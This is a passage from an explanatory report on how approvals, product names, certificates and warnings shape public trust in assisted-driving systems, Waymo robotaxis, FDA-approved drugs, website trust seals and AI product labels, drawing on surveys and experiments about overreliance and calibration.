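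Approval of a Level 3 system covers how the car drives within its set conditions, but it can't ensure that the driver will be ready to take over. In Körber's simulation of a Level 3 car, drivers who had read promotional material about the car took over later. Few people own a Level 3 car, so there is little evidence from real roads.

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* explains that British law distinguishes systems that can drive safely and legally without human monitoring from those that always need a driver in charge. Only the first kind can be listed or authorised as self-driving. British buyers will therefore be able to learn from the authorisation whether anyone has to watch the road, while American buyers have to work this out from the manual.

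### An approval that assumes an attentive driver

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD ("Full Self-Driving") Supervised, a Level 2 system. RDW said at the same time that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately, and sensors check their eyes and hands. Drivers must also complete a tutorial and a quiz before first using the system, according to The Next Web (2026).

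RDW's main safety claim was that using the system "correctly" contributes to road safety. Like the proofs about ACAS X, this claim assumes that a person will act a certain way, but in this case overconfidence undermines that assumption, because a driver who trusts the system too much is likely to stop supervising it.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, raised this problem within days in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would become overconfident after weeks or months. It also asked for the evidence of a safety benefit, since research had found no convincing sign that assisted driving prevents more crashes than the emergency braking and lane-keeping aids already required in European cars.

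RDW gave more detail in June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 RDW test runs over more than 3,000 hours and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. RDW kept some information confidential because manufacturers share trade secrets during type approval. RDW had first called the system "safer than" other driver assistance systems, but in June called it "at least as safe as" them. The explanation does not cover how RDW assessed drivers' overconfidence after long use.

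By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system approved, "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car, hardly enough for most drivers to grow complacent. The total distance is also too small to show much about serious crashes. There are roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven on Dutch roads, so ordinary driving would cause about 0.1 deaths over 24 million kilometres. For more common incidents, finding none over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 8 million kilometres. The evidence should improve, because RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

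Some features of an approved system may also surprise the public. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Dutch version could drive up to 50% above the speed limit it detected. Someone who assumed that an approved car would obey the law would be wrong. RDW warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, so neither the Dutch approval nor the US record, good or bad, applies directly to the other version.

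### What a product name suggests

Drivers see the name of a system far more often than any certificate, and researchers have studied the effects of names more carefully. But carmakers choose these names, and a name is not a guarantee, because it includes no claim that anyone has tested the system against a requirement.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested five names for Level 2 systems in a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, and judged whether various activities would be safe while the system was on. Interviewers did not mention the carmaker or describe the system. Drivers were most likely to call each activity safe when the system was named "Autopilot", the name Tesla uses.

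*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of people who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the other names. About 800 people judged each name, so the 15-point gap for taking hands off the wheel is unlikely to be due to chance.

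Because the names were assigned at random, the difference must come from the names or from what people associate with them. Many respondents probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's and had heard claims about the brand, so the word alone may not explain the whole difference.

One of the other four names was Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only system of the five that did not warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. It monitored their eyes instead. Super Cruise was the system designed for hands-free driving, but a different system's name most encouraged people to let go of the wheel. People's beliefs followed the name rather than the system's capability, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

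AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The survey had no comparison group that heard a plainer name, so it does not show that the names caused this expectation.

### A favourable name on the road

Surveys cannot show whether a name still matters once people have driven the car. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), participants learned about the Level 2 system in a production car and then drove it on a freeway for about 35 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to materials that emphasised either the system's capabilities or its limits, though both versions contained the same basic safety information. Some participants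 read a short guide, others watched a video, and the rest got a demonstration on the road.

Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay attention constantly, but those whose materials emphasised the system's capabilities were more confident in it and more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. Their confidence extended to matters the materials had not covered. A person can therefore know the rule about supervision and still overestimate the system, so a quiz that tests only the rule would not detect the overestimate.

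One set of materials called the system "AutonoDrive" and the other called it "DriveAssist". Many differences between the groups persisted after the drive and some grew, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which sponsored the research. Participants also tended to become more confident overall, sometimes about situations that the system could not handle. Half an hour of smooth driving gives plenty of evidence that a system can stay in its lane, but almost none about how it responds when a lorry blocks the road.

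The experiment changed both the name and the emphasis of the materials, so it can't separate their effects. The type of training also had an effect. People who got the demonstration found it the most useful, but they kept their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals longest, and were least likely to respond promptly when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

Earlier work suggests that longer experience can correct some beliefs but not others. Singer and Jenness describe an experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people read about adaptive cruise control and then used it in a simulator three times over six weeks. The group whose description left out the system's problems started with high trust, but it fell with experience until it was the lowest of any group. In a later study with 15 drivers, people tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training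 if they never encountered them on the road. Overstating what a system can do may therefore end up lowering trust when the omitted problems are common, but drivers could forget a warning about a rare problem by the time they need it.

Many buyers may not get an accurate account of safety-critical systems from dealers. When researchers in the Boston area posed as customers at dealers for six brands, many salespeople described these systems inadequately or wrongly.

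### How owners use assistance systems

IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems, none of which could safely replace a driver. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

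The ranking differs from that in the name survey, where "Autopilot" led clearly. With samples of this size, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot could be as small as one point, but Super Cruise owners certainly weren't far behind. Super Cruise's design and advertising may explain this, since it lets drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex, and people who want a car that drives itself may have chosen these systems. The survey can't separate these causes.

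About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users reported that their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some confused a temporary pause with a lockout, which is a penalty for ignoring warnings. Yet most who had received attention reminders called them helpful, so drivers who trust a system too much don't necessarily object to being monitored.

Observations of drivers support the surveys. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study that linked a Volvo system to more distraction, and another that followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The link doesn't prove that the automation caused the distraction, because people tend to switch these systems on when the road is easy, and they might look at their phones more then anyway. The Tesla study recorded attention warnings,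 but at the time Autopilot measured attention only by force on the steering wheel, so a driver could hold the wheel and read a message without triggering a warning.

In a 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, cited overreliance on Tesla's Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash. NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It criticised Tesla for combining a permissive system with weak checks on driver engagement. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen those checks, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy worked. According to ETSC, the NTSB concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two more fatal crashes.

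These findings show that overreliance kills people, but not how often, because investigators examine crashes and not the many trips on which drivers stopped paying attention without crashing or noticed the car's mistakes and corrected them. The findings also can't show that official approval encouraged the misuse, since US regulators had not approved the system before it was sold.

### Rules about what carmakers may call their systems

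In November 2023, California's DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. Tesla's website had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that both terms were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

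Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But on 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV announced that the matter was settled, Tesla sued to overturn the decision. It argues that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*. There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

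In a separate case, Californian buyers accuse Tesla of overstating what its cars' hardware could do. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the buyers could not sue as a group, because they could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked for a rehearing. Whether people see a claim matters for guarantees too, because in Schlicker and colleagues' model, a cue can affect someone's trust only if it reaches them. A statement on a website may not reach everyone who buys the car.

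European officials pressed for a new name as part of the approval process. Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading, and in October 2026 Tesla began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. RDW approved the new name for the car's display and manual. Lambert describes the change as part of a deal in which Germany supports approval across the EU. On its German website, Tesla still promised that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and called it seven times safer than human drivers. If emphasis matters as much as Singer and Jenness found, a plainer name may not change drivers' expectations much if the text stays the same.

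Britain has gone further by restricting the words used in advertising. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use eight terms to promote vehicles that lack authorisation as self-driving, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). The terms include "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026). Companies may also use them for vehicles on the existing government list. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself, which a carmaker could do without using any of the eight terms.

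### What names show about certificates

After January 2027, "self-driving" in a British advertisement will imply that the government has listed or authorised the vehicle. The term will then work as a guarantee, and a more useful one than most, because it covers what a driver most needs to know. Drivers could still read too much into it. A car might be authorised only for motorways, and a driver who hears "self-driving" could expect it to drive itself in town.

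The evidence on names applies only indirectly to certificates. It shows that one or two words can change what people think a machine can do, even when they also receive correct safety information. A certificate may have a similar effect, especially if it says "safe" or "approved" without mentioning the conditions. But "type-approved" means only that an official has approved the product. Unlike "Autopilot", it doesn't suggest what the driver may do, so people may not conclude anything from it about whether they can take their hands off the wheel. The effect of a certificate could therefore be much smaller, as it was for the robo-advisor.

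Researchers could use the Dutch system to separate the effects of the name and the approval, because its name changed while its approval remained. They could compare the number of attention warnings in the months before and after October 2026. However, existing owners will remember the old name, and software updates could also change the number of warnings, so comparing new owners under each name would be more convincing.

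### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

A passenger in a driverless taxi does not have to supervise the driving. Passengers rely on the car by getting in, and other people rely on it by sharing the road with it. The sensible question is whether it drives well enough. Waymo, the largest American operator, offers three kinds of evidence that it does.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Waymo has published its method for building one and has had outside auditors review parts of its safety programme. Auditors can find gaps in the argument or discover that staff did not follow the company's procedures. Like a process certificate, their review is indirect evidence about what the cars will do, and the company usually decides what they examine.

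Waymo also holds state permits, and it publishes crash statistics. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026. This evidence is far more direct than any audit and far more extensive than what supports most guarantees. Its main weaknesses are that Waymo did the analysis itself and that the result depends on how well the human benchmark matches the streets where Waymo drives. The distance is also short for judging deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving would result in only about three over that distance.

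On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video of another incident showed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the DMV found that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

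Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such pause in 2026. City rides continued, at more than half a million a week.

The 82% figure is consistent with the ban because it counts only injury crashes. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone isn't counted, but it may still endanger road workers, since whether anyone gets hurt depends partly on where the workers are standing.

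An average can also hide a weakness in one setting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, 50 of them on freeways, and that driverless cars had 180, 75 of them on freeways. The driverless cars would have had 82% fewer injury crashes overall and 89% fewer in the city, but 50% more on freeways. There is no evidence that Waymo's freeway crash rate was worse than that of human drivers, but the overall figure could not rule it out.

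Driverless cars also repeat mistakes in a way that people don't. If one person misreads a set of cones, the next will often get it right. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so three cars that enter one closure probably share a single fault. That fault could reappear at every similar closure until engineers fix it, and a successful fix could remove it from the whole fleet at once.

The DMV's response was specific to the problem. It removed freeways, but not city streets, from Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the faults. A member of the public with the same functional specificity would not draw conclusions about city rides from the closures, or about construction zones from the 82% figure.

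### Whether public trust follows approvals, statistics or incidents

Passengers can learn very little about safety from their own rides. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a driverless taxi has 82% fewer, or 0.72, someone who rides 1,000 miles a year would expect one injury crash in 250 years with human drivers and one in about 1,400 years with the taxi. They would not notice the difference, so their trust has to come from approvals, published statistics, news or other people.

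The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), the best long-running survey, suggests that approvals and statistics have done little to raise public trust in automated vehicles. It draws on nationally representative samples of about 2,000 people a year. Trust that Level 2 technology reduces crashes rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated taxis also fell, while Waymo obtained more permits and drove many millions of miles.

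Drivers' trust seems poorly matched to the safety evidence. They now most trust automation that they must supervise, although ETSC and others doubt that it prevents more crashes than simpler aids. They trust Level 4 less, even though Waymo's fleet, the largest, has a strong safety record. But the survey asked about the technology in general, and someone who thinks Waymo is safe might reasonably distrust a future rival.

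Some of the change could come from people wavering between surveys. Among 316 drivers who answered an early survey and another in 2024 or 2025, more than half of those who had preferred Level 4 or 5 moved to a lower level, and about half of those who had preferred Level 0 or 1 moved to a higher one. But if people were only wavering, about as many would move down as up. Of all 316, about 35% moved down and 23% moved up, so there seems to have been a real shift away from high automation, at least among these drivers, who were not a representative sample.

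The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes shaped opinion. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over the same years, so a general loss of faith in automation is unlikely. People may have responded to bad news about cars, or they may believe that roads are harder to automate than rails. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in Level 5 vehicles, and 68% about hacking, so crashes may not be the only worry.

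The survey also takes place only once a year, around July or August, so each wave mixes the effects of a year's permits, crashes, advertisements and first rides. The effect of an approval or incident in November would be measured only eight or nine months later, along with that of everything since. A ban like California's is both an official decision and news of a failure, so researchers could not tell which of the two had caused even a sudden fall in trust.

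Researchers could separate these influences by offering people a choice of driverless taxis that vary randomly in government approval, outside audits, crash record and recent incidents, as Bracic and colleagues did with medical AI. Such experiments are scarce for driverless vehicles. They would show how much each kind of information affects people's choices when they see it. One version could also test for over-reading by telling everyone about a failure on freeways, then asking whether they would take the same taxi across town.

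## What people think a certificate covers and whether explanation corrects them

Researchers can measure over-reading most easily when a guarantee has a settled meaning to compare people's answers with. FDA drug approval is a well-studied case. The agency approves a drug only if it concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular use. A drug can meet that standard even if it works only modestly, is no better than older treatments or has serious side effects.

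### What the public thinks drug approval means

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, physicians at Dartmouth College, published a survey and experiment with 2,944 American adults. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% of participants believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

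The first question probably missed milder misunderstandings, since someone who thinks every approved drug is "very effective" also expects too much. But some people agree with almost any survey statement, which would inflate both figures.

An FDA survey of 1,744 adults found less confusion about the standard for approval than about which products need approval. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, more than half understood that the FDA weighs a prescription drug's benefits against its risks, and only 17.5% thought that an approved drug would cure the condition it was prescribed for. But 69.3% thought that the FDA approves all over-the-counter drugs, and 24.9% thought that it approves dietary supplements. In fact, companies can sell many over-the-counter drugs without individual approval if they follow general rules for the active ingredients, and supplements need no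 approval.

The word "authorised" can also cover very different amounts of evidence. The European Medicines Agency can recommend a conditional authorisation for a promising medicine on preliminary data, and the company must then complete further studies. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) reports 89 such authorisations by the end of 2023, almost half of them from the last four years. Regulators revoked one in less than three years, while another was still conditional after ten. A patient who hears only that a medicine is "authorised" can't tell whether the evidence is complete.

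### What doctors and pharmacists know about approval

Professionals mostly know the basic standard for drug approval but overestimate the evidence it requires. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a survey of 226 American pharmacists. Of those who answered the questions about approval, 91% knew it typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. Only 58% knew it doesn't mean the drug is as effective as other approved drugs, and 83% wrongly thought the results have to be statistically significant, clinically significant or both. Fewer than one in ten invited pharmacists took part, and most who did had specialist certification, so the average pharmacist may know less.

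*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives examples of how little an approval can imply about a drug's benefit. The leader of the FDA's review team for the sleeping pill Rozerem judged its effect statistically significant but of "marginal clinical significance". The FDA approved the drug, and the official label did not mention this doubt. The agency's medical and statistical reviewers recommended against approving a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept because the dose had missed the target for a meaningful benefit. The FDA approved that dose too, and the label did not mention the reviewers' objection.

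Doctors can't always correct their beliefs by reading a drug's label. The manufacturer writes the label and the FDA reviews and approves it, though many doctors assume the FDA writes it. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in *New cancer drug approvals* that the FDA reported to clinicians less than half of the important uncertainties about the trials for cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the unreported uncertainties were relevant cues that weren't available to clinicians.

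The FDA's choice of words has caused further confusion. Since 2012 the agency has been able to designate a drug for a serious condition as a "breakthrough therapy" when early evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The designation speeds up development and review but does not guarantee that later trials will confirm the improvement. In a randomized experiment by Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015), members of the public thought a new drug was more effective when its description called it a "breakthrough" than when it gave only the facts. In *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards*, Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016) found that most doctors would choose a "breakthrough" drug over an otherwise identical one.

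In Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers?*, Woloshin supports faster review for serious conditions and objects only to the terminology, which can lead doctors and patients to think that drugs are safer or more effective than the data indicate. People apply the everyday meaning of "breakthrough" regardless of its regulatory definition, much as drivers did with "Autopilot".

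### Seals and padlocks on websites

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an assurance covers and what people think it covers. They first applied it to people who took a clean audit of a company's accounts as a promise that the company was sound. Houston and Taylor (1999) found a similar gap for WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to online shops after examining their business practices and how they handled orders and customers' data. Consumers thought the seal also covered the quality of the goods.

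*Why Trust Seals Don't Work* (Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey, 2012) tracked the eyes of 60 experienced online shoppers as they judged websites with and without trust seals. About four in ten did not notice any of the seals. Those who did rated the websites as more trustworthy, but some of them thought a seal makes any website legitimate.

The padlock that web browsers used to show beside an address is closer to a mathematical proof. It meant that the connection was encrypted and that the browser had checked a certificate for the site's address. The cryptography is strong, but a fraudster who registers a plausible address can get a certificate as easily as a bank can, so the padlock didn't show that whoever ran the site was honest.

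When Google announced in 2023 that its Chrome browser would drop the padlock, it reported that only 11% of participants in its research understood precisely what the symbol meant. Nearly all phishing sites displayed the padlock too. A symbol that honest and fraudulent sites are equally likely to display doesn't help visitors tell them apart. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon for site settings and continued to mark unencrypted sites as "not secure".

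Google gave up trying to explain the guarantee and warned people only when it was missing. That makes sense when almost every legitimate product has the guarantee. It would not work for AI certificates yet, because most good products have no certificate, so the warnings would appear nearly everywhere.

Some consumers react to seals with suspicion instead. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, ran an online experiment with 757 people. Those who found a seal unreliable or its issuer hard to believe were more sceptical. Sceptical participants felt less protected and were more likely to suspect the website's owner of trying to manipulate them. Companies typically pay between $2,500 and $75,000 a year for a seal that may make some customers more suspicious.

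Such doubts can be justified. Lins and colleagues mention that the US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe, the certifier Edelman studied, $200,000 because more than 1,000 websites displayed its seal without an adequate check. But people who doubt every seal are no better calibrated than people who believe them all, because neither group distinguishes strict certifiers from lax ones.

Lins and colleagues also criticise earlier research for using famous seals and introducing them favourably to participants. Experiments that do the same with AI certificates could make them look more persuasive than they will be in the market.

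### The assurance people say they want from AI

Gillespie and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, and about three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, independent review and certification. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people might support minimum standards for AI systems in general, whereas the Act's requirements depend on how risky a system is.

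Participants in the 2024 seal study most wanted the verification seals they understood least. Pfeuffer points to research in which people often assumed without good reason that AI products in areas such as health care and recruitment already had safeguards like those the European Commission's experts proposed. People who believe that the FDA approves supplements make the same mistake. Someone who makes this mistake has no reason to look for a certificate or to worry when there isn't one.

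Lay people and experts also differ on what would make a certificate credible. In the interviews that OwnYourAI summarises, lay users wanted strict laws and penalties against fraudulent certificates, while experts preferred technical protection such as cryptographic labels. Experts added that certification of a medical decision aid should assess how well the doctor and the AI perform together. Patients care whether the doctor will reach the right diagnosis with the software, and a certificate that covers only the software doesn't establish that.

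### Short explanations and fact boxes

Schwartz and Woloshin's 2011 study also tested whether a brief explanation could improve people's choices. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one that had only lowered cholesterol and one that had reduced heart attacks. Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Participants also chose between a newly approved heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. A random third of participants got no explanation. Another third read that surrogates don't always translate into benefits for patients (for the cholesterol drugs) or that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe (for the heartburn drugs). The last third read the same explanation plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

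| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

In both cases the explanation changed the choice of about 29% of the people who would otherwise have picked the drug with weaker evidence (12 of 41 and 19 of 66). That is a good result for a sentence or two, but most of those people still chose that drug. The advice had no measurable further effect, and with nearly 1,000 people in each group, it is unlikely to have added more than about four points.

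The explanation therefore improved decisions, although Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes that the choices were hypothetical. It did not correct people's general beliefs about the FDA, because it concerned the evidence for particular drugs. People may not need to know what a regulator does if they know which questions it has left unresolved about the product they are considering.

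Schwartz and Woloshin's Drug Facts Box goes further with a one-page table of how often patients had each benefit and side effect with and without the drug. The box for Abilify, an add-on treatment for depression, shows that compared with a placebo, the drug gave an extra 11% of patients a clinically important response and an extra 21% severe restlessness. In a national trial of 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements.

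Standard advertisements are a weak comparison, since the two physicians had found that only 13% of magazine drug advertisements gave any data on benefits. They were also shareholders in Informulary, a company they had co-founded. Still, a gap of 37 points is far too large to be due to chance. Most people could also read the box, and participants in one study answered four out of five questions correctly on average. Few of the remedies researchers have tried for over-reading have improved both comprehension and choices.

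Warnings can also change decisions without clearly improving them. In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla asked 1,105 American adults in 2025 to imagine being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer after two earlier treatments. In the scenario, her doctor mentions Zenova, a fictional drug the FDA has just approved. Participants saw a table of its benefits and risks, said whether they would take it, read one of five statements about a gap in the evidence, and then answered again. The share likely to take it fell from 67.4% to 57.3%.

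Part of that drop may be ordinary wavering, which can't be ruled out because no group answered twice without reading a warning. The reported odds ratio of 2.98 implies that about 167 people changed from likely to unlikely and about 56 changed the other way. Those 56 are about 16% of the people who were first unlikely to take the drug, and the warning probably didn't make them want it. If the people who were first likely to take it wavered at the same rate, about 116 of the 167 would have changed their answers anyway, and the true effect would be nearer 5 points than 10.

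The warnings hardly affected what people expected of the drug. The share who were certain that it would work well fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Refusing the drug is also not obviously the better decision for a woman with few alternatives. The experiment did find, however, that 91% thought doctors and patients should always hear about uncertainties in a drug's evidence.

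Researchers are still working out what a fact label for medical AI should contain. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) designed labels for two imaginary tools and discussed them with 18 heart patients. One summary described an app as 84% accurate, recommended by clinicians and cleared by the FDA. If nobody had evaluated a device in the real world, the label was to include a clear notice of this. The patients wanted more detail and valued outside signs of quality such as regulatory status.

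Yoo and colleagues consulted regulatory experts about the label's wording, including the technical name for the app's type of clearance. That makes the label accurate, but few patients are likely to know what "510(k) clearance" means. The study shows what information patients asked for, but it did not measure decisions, so it does not show whether that information would help them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with similar labels, information about approval made people less inclined to seek a second opinion, which could leave them worse off.

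### Disclosure in a market with bad systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how disclosing information about AI systems' quality affected people's performance. They simulated a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. A system's quality depended on its accuracy score and its data quality score, which represented how well that accuracy would carry over to new cases. Participants saw neither score, only the accuracy score, or both.

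The accuracy score resembles a guarantee with limited scope, because a system can score well and still be a lemon. Erlei and colleagues compared participants with a perfectly rational reasoner who uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that a system is a lemon. To illustrate how such a reasoner would act, suppose, using partly invented numbers, that good systems are right 90% of the time, lemons 50% and the participant 65%, and that the accuracy score exposes half of the lemons.

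| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a system chosen at random | Accuracy of a system chosen from those with good scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 86% |
| 6 | 66% | 73% |
| 8 | 58% | 63% |

With two or six lemons, the participant should always delegate, and the score makes delegating more worthwhile. With eight, the participant should work alone even with the score, because most of the systems that look good are lemons.

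Participants fell short of this standard when they had no information. They delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slowly from experience. The accuracy score helped them avoid lemons and considerably improved their performance when lemons were rare or moderately common, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. When lemons were most common, the score helped less and participants also became worse at using it.

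The score changed which systems people chose but not how often they delegated. Under full disclosure, with both scores shown, participants facing the most lemons avoided them but still delegated only about 58% of their predictions, even though the systems they used were right 90% of the time. They lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

This is some of the best evidence that disclosure improves decisions, and it supports giving people a simple, true score even if it is incomplete. But the participants could compare ten systems side by side, while a hospital nurse usually has one program and has to decide when to check it.

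### Grades instead of seals

A graded label avoids some of the ambiguity of a seal that a product either has or lacks, but its design can affect trust independently of the grade. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people three-level labels for data security and privacy, some as text and some as a traffic-light graphic. Higher grades raised trust and lowered anxiety in both formats. But people trusted products more with a text label than with a graphic one, and they would pay more for a better grade when it came as a graphic.

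Since the grades were the same, differences between the products can't explain the difference in trust. Companies that could choose the format would have a reason to pick the one that suited them. The experiment did not test whether grades improve decisions.

Erlei and colleagues review better evidence from other markets. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public ratings of health care providers also influenced patients' choices, but led some providers to be selective about which patients they took. AI developers could similarly improve whatever the grade measures and neglect the rest. When food companies could choose whether to publish nutritional information, those with healthy products usually did and those with unhealthy ones often didn't. A graded label for AI would probably have to be compulsory for low grades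 to appear on any products.

### General warnings and specific ones

Many AI products come with a warning to check their answers. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such warnings in four experiments with 131 people, at Paderborn University and online. Participants sorted geometric figures into categories or judged whether pictures were real or fake, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the advice much worse during one phase. Half of the conditions used neutral instructions, and the other half told participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice critically.

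The sceptical instruction worsened performance and didn't measurably change people's ratings of trust or distrust. In both conditions, trust rose after the advice got worse, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Participants seem not to have noticed the decline, even when they had been told to be careful.

One possible explanation is that a general warning makes people reject good advice along with bad. The radiographer in the earlier example accepted 14 of the aid's 20 good answers and 6 of its 10 bad ones, and got 18 right. Suppose a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. The radiographer then accepts 10 good answers and keeps 6 correct answers of their own, for a total of 16. With a worse aid that is right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, the same warning would raise the total from 15 to 17. A general warning has the opposite effect to a general seal of approval,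 but neither helps people tell good advice from bad.

Telling people where an aid fails works better, because it can improve calibration instead of only raising trust. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 people AI advice on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, and told some of them how well the AI did on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could make the person and the AI more accurate together, because people caught more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was strong.

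The descriptions did what a good statement of scope should do for a proof. They were also easy to apply because participants could see which kind of bird or image they were looking at. A driver can likewise see when a warning about rain applies, but a nurse can't tell which records contain a wrong weight without checking them.

### Wording with evidence behind it

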